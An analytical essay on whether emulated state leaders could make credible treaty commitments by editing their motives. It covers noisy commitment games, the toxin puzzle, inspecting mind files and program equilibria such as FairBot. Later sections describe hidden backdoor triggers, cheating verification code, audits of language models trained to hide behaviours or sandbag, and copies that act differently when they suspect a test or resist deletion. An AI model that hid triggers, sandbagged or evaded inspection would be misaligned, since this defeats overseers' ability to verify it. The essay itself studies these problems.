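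*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes exceptions to the rule that hidden commitments achieve nothing. Whether delegation helps when the other side cannot observe it depends on the type of delegation, whether the players meet repeatedly, and how likely the other side is to find out. In repeated dealings, a rival might learn about a leader's motives from its past conduct. That would do little for a rising state that can break its promise only after it has become strong, because by then B's best chance to attack has passed.

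### What if observation is almost perfect?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of error in observing a commitment can destroy its value. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game like Bagwell's example. The first mover chooses S or C, and the second mover sees a signal of that choice before also choosing S or C. Each cell lists the first mover's payoff first, in German marks.

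| | Second mover plays S | Second mover plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **First mover plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The second mover does best by matching the first. If the signal is perfect, the first mover plays S, the second matches it, and the first gets 4.80 instead of the 3.20 it would get by playing C.

Now suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A second mover that is certain the first has played S will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The first mover can then switch to C and collect 6.40, so S followed by S is no longer an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, the first mover plays C and the second plays C whatever the signal.

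Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, there is always a randomised equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the game above with 1% noise, the first mover plays S 99% of the time. The second mover always plays S after a signal of S, and does so about 49% of the time after a signal of C, which leaves the first mover no better off playing C than S. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the point to larger games in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. For all but specially chosen payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise remains approximately an outcome when a little noise is added.

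Huck and Müller's experiment supported the reply. They assigned 40 economics students to each level of noise, half of them as first movers. Each student played five rounds, with a new opponent each time. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 first movers chose S in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise discouraged inexperienced players from committing, but more of them learned to commit over the five rounds.

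Other theoretical work supports Bagwell. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) applied many models of learning and evolution to his example and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which commitment is worthless. Similarly, *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that if observing the commitment has even a small cost for the second mover, then in many standard games the players do no better than if the commitment were invisible. A second mover who already expects the commitment has no reason to check, and a first mover whom nobody will check has no reason to commit. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational.

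The same reasoning can be applied to the rising state. Suppose B gets a report on whether A's leader has made the edit, and the report is wrong with probability e. A leader who only pretends to be bound takes 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 afterwards, which is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 to A and 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6 to B. War is worth 1 to A. So peace is worth 2 more than war to an honest A and 7.4 more to a pretender. If B keeps the peace after a good report and attacks after a bad one, editing beats pretending when

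2(1 − e) > 7.4e,

which means that the report must be wrong less than about 21% of the time.

Bagwell's difficulty then returns. If A's leader always edits, B should dismiss every bad report as a mistake, so the leader can safely pretend to have edited. In the randomised equilibrium with e at 1%, the leader makes the edit more than 99% of the time, B attacks after roughly three-quarters of bad reports, and war breaks out in about 1.2% of cases, whereas it is certain without the edit. A small error rate therefore does little harm if van Damme and Hurkens are right about which equilibrium rational states would reach, but it removes the whole benefit of the edit if Bagwell is right. If the experiment is a guide, real players behave as van Damme and Hurkens predict, though its subjects were students playing for a few marks, with no lives at stake and five attempts to learn from.

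### Can people already see a conscience?

Frank's theory requires people to recognise trustworthy strangers more often than they would by chance. Frank tested this in 1993 with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, in an experiment described in *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016). The experimenters put 99 students who did not know each other into groups of three, and each group talked for 30 minutes. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, with the same payoffs as above, in dollars. They could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. Each student also predicted what the other two would do, and these 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

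Sparks and colleagues first tried to replicate the result with 60 participants and found no accuracy above chance. They then ran two more studies and pooled all three with the original and two replications by other teams, for a total of nearly 1,400 predictions. The combined data confirmed that people can predict each other's choices better than chance after a short conversation, even when the other person has a reason to deceive them.

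*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) found a limit to this ability. Its 105 student participants talked for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Two-thirds of the later choices were cooperative, but the students could not tell who would cooperate. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the face or hands, which earlier research had linked to defection, did not predict it either. Manson and colleagues suggest that when people know about the game and can discuss it, others judge whether they are lying rather than what their character is. A treaty negotiation is more like the announced game, since both sides know what they are promising.

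Beating chance is a low standard for a state. In the prisoner's dilemma where B replies to A, A should cooperate if B is more than 50% likely to return cooperation. In the rising-state example, B should keep the peace only if A's leader is more than 63% likely to be bound, and B loses most of what it has if it is mistaken. Leaders are also likely to be better liars than the average student.

Frank's mechanism depends on signs of honesty that are hard to fake, and editing could make them easier to fake. An emulation that could give itself a conscience might instead give itself only the outward signs of one, such as a blush or a steady voice. The more easily leaders can edit their motives, the less their manner reveals about those motives, and the more a rival would need to examine the motives directly.

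### Is it rational to keep the promise when the time comes?

Even if B can see the edit perfectly, philosophers disagree about whether the bound leader acts rationally when it gives up 6 to keep its word. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) shows the difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention. The money will arrive before the time comes to drink, and you can keep it without drinking. Kavka concluded that a rational person probably cannot win. You know that tomorrow you will have the money and no reason to drink, so tonight you cannot sincerely intend to drink.

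A rising state that promises restraint has the same problem, except that the reward is peace instead of a million dollars. Even a perfect scanner doesn't help a leader who expects to have no reason to keep the promise. Kavka's rules forbid tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention. Motive editing is much like that trick, but treaty negotiations have no rule against it. A person who acquired a strong enough aversion to not drinking the toxin would have a reason to drink it tomorrow, and so could intend tonight to do so.

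Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) imagines a good person who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be pointless and wrong, so a good and rational person could not form the intention. Kavka concluded that it might be right for such a person to deliberately corrupt themselves, becoming someone who would retaliate.

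In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who makes himself irrational on purpose. A robber breaks into his house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The man has called the police, but they will take fifteen minutes, and he thinks the robber will probably kill the family even after getting the gold. So he takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run before the police arrive. Parfit thought taking the drug was rational but what the man did under its influence was still irrational.

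David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always takes the option that is best for them at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people they expect to cooperate in return, even when betrayal would pay more. Gauthier did not assume that people can read each other perfectly. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools and exploits a constrained one. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above, everyone starts from the 1 point of mutual defection. A constrained maximiser gains 1 with probability rp and loses 1 with probability (1 − r)q, while a straightforward maximiser gains 2 with probability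 rq. Constraint pays better when

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population is constrained, recognition has to be more than three times as likely as being fooled.

Parfit's drugged man is a counterexample to the claim that an act is rational if it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that this makes it rational to ask a robber to kill your children. Gauthier could say that constrained maximisers do better by their own standards, and that a theory of rationality that leaves its followers worse off is a poor one. His critics answer that a theory isn't flawed just because other people reward irrational dispositions. The disagreement is about whether rationality applies to each act on its own or to the policy the act belongs to.

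Gauthier later narrowed his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), proposing that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never adopted the plan. The rising state's promise passes this test because A gets 3 by keeping it, whereas without it B would have attacked and A would have got 1. The declining state's threat to retaliate fails. If B waits, relying on its threat, and then has to carry it out, it gets at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, whereas attacking at once would have given it 5.

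The dispute matters less for an edited leader. Once the leader has an aversion worth more than 6, it prefers to keep the promise, and doing so is rational under the standard theory. One can still object that by its original values the leader gives up 6 for nothing at that moment, but those values also recommended the edit, since otherwise A would have got 1. The dispute is sharper over retaliation, because if the threat fails, the edit has achieved nothing by the leader's original values.

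### Does the right theory of rationality make editing unnecessary?

If Gauthier is right, a rational leader needs no aversion to breaking its promise, because it already has a reason to keep it. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, leads to a similar conclusion. An agent that follows it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, taking into account that others may have predicted that output. In their example, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will rescue him only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 in town. Her predictions are almost always right, but she cannot make him pay. Under the standard theory, he would keep the money once he was safe, so she leaves him to die. Under functional decision theory, he would pay, so she rescues him. A rising state whose leader reasoned in this way would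 stay within 0.3 for the same reason.

Assadi notes that writers sometimes link functional decision theory to the idea that advanced AI systems will coordinate very easily. He adds that the case for transparent code and self-modification as aids to coordination holds whichever decision theory one accepts. An agent that follows the standard theory can foresee that it will be tempted to break a commitment, and can edit itself to remove the temptation. Whether the agent needs this edit depends on its decision theory, but in either case its rival has to verify that it will keep the commitment.

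For an emulation of a human politician, editing would probably still be useful, because a person can accept a theory without being disposed to act on it. A president who finds Gauthier convincing now may find an adviser's objections more convincing in ten years, when six-tenths of a territory depends on the answer. Without the edit, B would also have to verify how the leader reasons about every relevant belief, which is a broader task than checking for an aversion to breaking one promise.

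A leader that follows functional decision theory could also justify breaking its promise, because the theory gives it a reason to keep the promise only if B chose peace based on a prediction of what the leader would do. If the leader came to believe that B would never have attacked anyway, it could conclude that it owed B nothing. An aversion to breaking promises applies whatever B's reasons were, but the leader can still persuade itself that taking 0.35 doesn't count as breaking the promise.

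## Could the other side verify a leader's motives by inspecting its mind?

The rising state, A, gains from editing its leader's motives only if the declining state, B, can detect the edit. Suppose A gives B the file of its emulated leader and lets B's inspectors copy it, run it and read every part. The inspectors have to establish that the leader has the aversion to breaking the promise and that nothing else in its mind would outweigh that aversion when the time comes. This is hard even if the file really is the mind of the leader in power and A doesn't mind revealing the secrets it contains.

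### Three ways to examine a file

Shulman lists three ways to learn an emulation's loyalties from its copies: exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of the software. He was describing a group of emulations that vets its own members, but a rival state would be examining an emulation whose government may have prepared it to deceive.

The inspectors can run a psychological test by starting a copy of the leader from the saved state and questioning it. A human subject remembers earlier interviews and learns what the interviewer wants to hear, but the inspectors can delete each copy and question a fresh one. They can ask the same thing in a thousand wordings, or tell one copy that the treaty is popular at home and the next that voters hate it, and compare the answers. A lying copy cannot find out what the others said, though copies of one mind may well invent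 the same story. The answers also show only what the leader believes about itself, and a sincere leader may be wrong about how it would act if it could take six-tenths of a territory.

In a staged situation, the inspectors feed false sensations to a copy's simulated body. The copy might find that ten years have passed, that A's army is now strong, and that its advisers want to demand 0.9 of the territory instead of the promised 0.3. An emulation can run faster than a brain, so the copy could live through the ten years in less than four days at a thousand times human speed. But the inspectors would have to invent a decade of news, colleagues and family life that a politician would find convincing.

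The inspectors could record every simulated neuron while a copy makes its decision, which no laboratory can do with a living human brain. They could also replay the same moment with one group of cells switched off and see whether the decision changes. If a copy breaks its promise only when those cells are off, the cells affect whether it keeps the promise, but working out what they do is much harder.

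### A complete copy is not an understood one

Engineers might build an emulation without understanding how it works, so inspectors could have a file that behaves like the leader without knowing why it does.

Neuroscientists already have this problem on a small scale. They have had a wiring map of the roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986 and still cannot work out from it everything the worm does, partly because the map lacks the connection strengths that a working emulation would include. But more data may not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip, in which they knew every transistor and connection. They disabled transistors one at a time while the chip ran three video games. Some transistors were essential to only one game because they carried out simple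 operations that only that game needed. A researcher who knew only these results might conclude that the transistors' function was to run that game. The inspectors could make the same mistake. The cells they switched off might produce the aversion, but they might instead store the memory of signing the treaty, or produce a general caution that will fade with age.

To read a motive from the file, the inspectors would need to know which patterns of activity stand for the treaty, the territory and the act of breaking a promise. People learn these things through different experiences, so the inspectors would probably have to work out much of the code separately for each leader. They would also need to know how the brain weighs guilt against gain, because the aversion in the example works only if it is worth more than 6, and a weaker aversion might look much the same. The aversion may not show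 up in brain activity until the leader considers cheating, so they would need a way to find it in the connections between cells. Finally, they would have to test the method on emulations whose motives they already knew, to learn how often it is wrong. Neuroscience cannot yet do any of this for a motive as specific as keeping one treaty.

A could make the task easier by handing over saved states from just before and just after the edit, so that any difference between them would be the work of A's engineers. The inspectors could run both versions through the same staged crises and check that only the edited one refuses to cheat. That would be good evidence that the aversion exists, but it wouldn't reveal an older motive, present in both files, that could outweigh it.

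### Dispositions that appear only under a rare trigger

A leader might be disposed to break the promise only if soldiers from B killed one of its children. Nobody need have planted this disposition, and the leader may not know about it. If the inspectors stage 10,000 crises and the copies keep the promise in all of them, a standard rule of statistics lets the inspectors be 95% confident that copies would break it in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 crises of the same kind. But if no child died in any of the staged crises, the result doesn't show what the leader would do after such a death.

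A government that wanted to cheat could choose a trigger that no inspector would find by chance. The leader might agree with its chief of staff to behave as if bound until it hears six particular words, picked at random from a list of 2,000. There are 64 billion billion such sequences, so inspectors who tried a million every second would need about two million years to go through them all. This trick requires no editing, since any human could do it. But the leader would remember the plan, so a copy might reveal it under questioning. Engineers who could edit precisely might prevent this by giving the aversion an exception for the six words and then deleting the leader's memory of having asked for it.

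### A subject that suspects a test

A leader who has agreed to an inspection knows that inspectors will test its copies, and each copy will remember agreeing. A copy that faces a crisis over the treaty has good reason to suspect that the crisis is staged. The inspectors could instead test a copy saved before the negotiations, which would not remember the agreement, but that copy would also lack the edited motive they want to verify.

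A leader's suspicion that it is being tested can help the inspectors if it cannot tell their tests from reality. Suppose the leader has not made the edit. If the crisis is real, breaking the promise gains A 6. If it is a test, B will learn that the promise is worthless and attack, which leaves A with 1 instead of 3. The leader therefore does better by breaking the promise only if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the crisis is real. If the inspectors run hundreds of copies through such tests, the leader can never be that confident, so it will keep its promise in a real crisis for fear of being a copy.

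This fails as soon as the leader has a way to recognise the real crisis. Any fact that A's government knows and B's inspectors don't would do, such as the chief of staff's six words. The copies would then behave well in every test, and the leader would cheat in the real crisis. Copies may also act differently from the leader because of what they expect to happen to them. Shulman expects self-concerned emulations, unlike the members of a superorganism, to try to escape deletion. A copy that expects deletion after the interview might say whatever it thinks will keep it running.

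### What does computer science rule out?

Some writers have argued that nobody can ever verify the motives of a mind in software, because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what a program does and not how its code is written. Rice showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

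*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which relies on a specially constructed program. In the case of a treaty, that program is an artificial leader that runs another program, X, in the background and breaks the treaty if and only if X finishes. Such a leader can be built for any X, so a procedure that could tell whether any possible leader will keep the treaty could also tell whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

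Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a given standard, so they recommend designing systems to guarantee this from the start instead of checking afterwards. They would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. Engineers could follow this advice for an emulated leader only by rebuilding the copied mind, which might change the leader.

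Rice's theorem is a much weaker obstacle for treaty inspectors than it sounds. It rules out a method that works on every possible program, but the inspectors have to judge only one leader, and people often prove things about particular programs. It also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit. To learn whether a leader would break its promise within ten years, the inspectors could in principle run its mind for ten years on every possible sequence of experiences. This is hopeless in practice, because even if the leader experienced only a single yes or no each second, there would be 2 to the power of 315 million sequences. The difficulty comes from the size of the mind and of the world it lives in, not from Rice's theorem.

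A result from cryptography is more worrying because it concerns particular systems that someone has deliberately tampered with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a program to approve or refuse loans. A dishonest firm can plant a backdoor in the program and keep a secret key that shows it how to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The bank can test the program on as many ordinary applications as it likes and find nothing wrong.

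*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) gives two ways to hide a backdoor. The first works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. Somebody who can run the model but not read its code has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. The second hides the backdoor even from somebody who has the complete model and its training data, but it works only for certain simple networks. The firm training the network uses the correct data and method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Both rest on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, have since hidden a backdoor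 from full inspection in a class of deeper networks, where even unlimited computing power would hardly help the inspector.

The signature method would work on an emulation if B's inspectors could only run copies of it. A's engineers could add code that checks every message the leader receives for the chief of staff's signature and changes the leader's disposition when it finds one. But inspectors who could read the file would see code with no counterpart in a brain. Hiding a backdoor from them would take something like the second method, which relies on the random numbers that an engineer feeds into training. Brains grow and learn without such an engineer, and nobody has shown how to hide a backdoor this way in a scanned brain. Someone who can write new dispositions into a brain might have enough freedom in how to write them to hide an exception, but this is speculation. Editors who cannot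 add one aversion without damaging the rest of the mind probably cannot add a hidden exception to it either.

Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and her co-authors suggest that the client could check how the firm trains the model, for example by supplying the random numbers itself. B's engineers could also be present when A scans and edits its leader. This seems more promising than inspecting the finished file, provided that B can be sure A makes no further edits. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it, but the method depends on regularities in the correct answers, and a leader's decisions about war have no set of correct answers. Another defence adds random noise to the model's input. For a leader, this might mean rewording every message so that the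 six words never arrive intact, but B does not control what A's leader hears.

### An inspection program that someone built to cheat

Even if the inspectors know what to look for, they need software they can trust to run the copies and report the findings. Assadi discusses a similar difficulty with "treaty bots", robots that two adversaries would build together to enforce an agreement. Each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the shared design. To show that this trust could be misplaced, he quotes an account of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to write C code that looked harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaved.

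The organisers set the 2015 task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. Two imaginary countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead is real without learning how it works. A program therefore compares the warhead's radiation with a trusted reference and outputs only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a version that normally gave the right answer but output "yes" for a fake under conditions the cheating country could arrange.

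*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports over 40 entries. About a third used the same trick, making the program calculate an undefined number that slips through the final comparison. The judges kept most of these off their shortlist because a careful reader would notice them or the cheating country could not realistically trigger them. *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016) gives the winning entry's complete source code, which is 66 lines long. Two of its files assume different memory sizes for the same type of number, so the program compares only the first half of the radiation readings and compresses them so much that a count of 10 looks similar to a count of 1,000. A cheating country could remove most of the nuclear material from a warhead and add something that gives off a strong signal in the half that the program ignores. If inspectors found the flaw, the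 country could call it an ordinary programming error.

Emulated leaders would invite the same kind of cheating. To protect its secrets, A might insist that the inspection software report only "bound" or "not bound", and B would then have to trust software that A had helped to write. A human brain, with tens of billions of neurons, is also far harder to check than sixty-six lines. If the inspectors did find a suspicious trigger in it, A could say that it was a quirk of the original person.

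The contest shows that such cheating is possible, but not how often it would succeed against reviewers with months to look for it. Assadi cites the researcher Lennart Heim's observation that Åkesson's trick might have failed in a programming language designed for mathematically proving code correct, though the two sides could still misread what a proof covered. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms inspections.

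### How often do auditors find hidden motives in AI models?

Audits of current AI models partly test Assadi's doubt that AI systems could read their own code. The auditors have advantages that treaty inspectors would want, including the complete file and the ability to run it as often as they like. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and avoid admitting it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which ran the model on many automatically written openings and collected its continuations. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the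 best tools that worked from its output. On the hardest models, whose training had penalised confessions, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. A government could similarly prepare its leader by rehearsing copies against mock inspectors and keeping the version that passed. But the audits also exposed some behaviours that appear only with a particular audience. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

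Britain's AI Security Institute tested auditors on models that hid their abilities unless they received a password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditing team classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five after it was allowed to retrain them. The institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that reading internal activity worked better than studying outputs, the reverse of the AuditBench result. The outputs revealed little because the models imitated weaker ones very closely, but decoy behaviours caused false alarms in the readings of internal activity. Retraining a model on a single correct example restored its full ability every time, but it improved honest models too, so it removed the deception without revealing which models had been deceptive. The researchers warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection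 rate. Both studies support Assadi's doubt as it applies to present tools, but they are weaker evidence about better tools, since AuditBench's investigator was a small AI model with a limited budget. However, Sheshadri and colleagues think that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually, as a person's do. The auditors also had to guess what they were looking for. Treaty inspectors could test directly for the aversion A claimed its leader had, but they would also be guessing when they looked for motives that might override it.

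## What can two agents agree on if each can read the other completely?

Suppose inspectors overcame these obstacles, so that A and B could each read the other's leader completely before deciding anything. They might still fail to agree, because each leader's decision can depend on what it reads in the other. Game theorists study this circular dependence using short computer programs, since they can work out exactly what such programs do.

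In a program game, the players face an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but each writes a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's text as input and returns an action, and the players get the payoffs for those two actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the idea and gave it a general theory, building on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The idea predates his paper. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with first showing that players could cooperate in this way, and notes that Ariel Rubinstein (1998) also proved a general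 theorem about such games. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the concept to Howard.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit this program in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, their texts match, so both cooperate and each gets 2.

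Suppose A submits a different program while B keeps the copy-matching one. B's program finds the difference and defects, so A gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than the 2 it gets by matching. A program that always defects would earn 3 against an unconditional cooperator, but here it earns only 1. The same holds for B, so the pair of copy-matching programs is a program equilibrium. Neither player needs to trust the other or expect to meet it again.

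This program's weakness is that it compares texts and ignores what they do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that if one programmer adds a comment, which has no effect on how the program runs, the two programs will defect against each other. The same happens if one program has a single extra character, or if the same rule is written in two different programming languages. Each player then gets 1, although both submitted essentially the same promise.

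*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. One could give it a list of approved texts, but somebody would have to choose them in advance. Either way, the two sides have to agree on the exact wording before they submit anything.

### Almost any deal can become stable

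Tennenholtz proved that the copy-matching trick works in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. His theorem uses each player's threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, since a player who defects always gets at least 1. Suppose every player submits the same program, which plays its part in an agreed outcome if all the texts match and otherwise holds the player whose text differs to its threat point. Then no player gains by submitting a different program, as long as the agreed outcome gives every player at least its threat point. Economists call results like this folk theorems, after a similar result about games that players repeat indefinitely.

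The theorem makes bad deals stable as well as good ones. Suppose the agents agree that A always cooperates while B cooperates only half the time. A gets 2 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 1, and B averages 2.5. A gets no more than it would from mutual defection, but it can't do better by submitting another program, because B's program would then defect. Mutual defection is also stable, because if B submits a program that always defects, A can do no better than defect as well.

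*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result from programs to any device that commits a player, such as an agent or a contract. Promises that depend on each other can conflict or leave the outcome open. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players each promise to do whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the promises. The paper avoids both problems by making each device respond to the other player's device instead of to the action that device produces.

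They illustrate the solution with a divorce. Each spouse may hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, and flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer does at least as well as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate. Either spouse may also negotiate without a lawyer, so the commitment is voluntary.

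Their theorem also covers deals that require a shared lottery. In one of their games, two players each choose to fight for a prize or give it up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give it up, both get 0. A coin toss for the prize would give each an average of 5. If the players randomise separately, sometimes both fight and sometimes both give up, so the best equal result they can reach is about 3.1 each. The players can hold a joint lottery by each submitting a secret digit, 0 or 1. One player wins if the digits match and the other wins if they differ, so neither can rig the result as long as the other chooses at random.

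Powell objected to settling an indivisible dispute by lottery because the loser could refuse to hand over the prize. With commitment devices, a player whose device refuses to hand it over would face an opponent who fights, and would get at most 2 instead of an average of 5.

In the example of the rising state, any fixed share of the territory between 0.1 and 0.5 for A gives both states at least as much as war. By the logic of the folk theorem, a suitable pair of programs could make any share in that range stable. Complete transparency would therefore solve the commitment problem in the model. The leaders would still have to agree on a share, though, and one might try to force a lopsided share by committing to fight for it.

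A deal that suits the two players may harm others. Kalai and colleagues note that when competing shops all promise to match each other's prices, charging the monopoly price becomes each shop's best choice, whatever the others do. Two emulated leaders might similarly use their ability to read each other to divide up a third country.

### Cooperation by proof

The copy-matching program would be more useful if it could recognise a cooperative program written in a different way. It could try to do this by running the other program and copying what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other running it, without end. There are ways to stop this regress, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that programs of this kind cannot support all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

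Barasz and colleagues use mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot reads the other program and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by coding them as numbers. If everything provable from these axioms is true, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when the other program will too.

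When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate. This result is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. It seems that both should fail to find a proof and then defect. Critch writes that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen asked about this, himself included, got it wrong at first.

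The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any statement P, if a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Critch explains why this is surprising using the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The axioms can prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" only if they can also prove the hypothesis itself, even though the first claim seems harmless.

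For two FairBots, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperates itself, which makes P true. This follows from the text of the programs, so the proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true". Logicians can construct such a sentence within arithmetic. The argument has four steps.

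1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L has a proof. Combining this with L gives a proof of P.
2. If P has a proof, then P is true, because of how the two FairBots work. So if L has a proof, P is true.
3. Step 2 is exactly what L states, so we have now proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, step 2 tells us that P is true.

The system can carry out all of these steps itself, so P has a proof, and each program finds it separately. Neither program has to go first, because the proof depends only on their two texts and exists before either one runs.

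The result depends on which action requires the proof. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it defect against each other, even though it seems more trusting than FairBot. The same argument applies, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

FairBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own. Barasz and colleagues show that it cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with versions that use different axioms, provided the two sets of axioms have enough in common. Oesterheld considers three proof-based programs and one that usually runs its opponent and copies the result, and shows that, with suitable settings, any two of the four cooperate. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them.

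A selfish player would see one weakness in FairBot, which gets 2 against a program that always cooperates when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column, assuming no limit on proof length.

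| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot's second check needs stronger axioms than its first. To prove that FairBot would defect against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search for a proof fails. This requires knowing that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction, since a system with a contradiction can prove anything. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if it contains no contradiction, cannot prove that it contains none, so PrudentBot adds this as an axiom.

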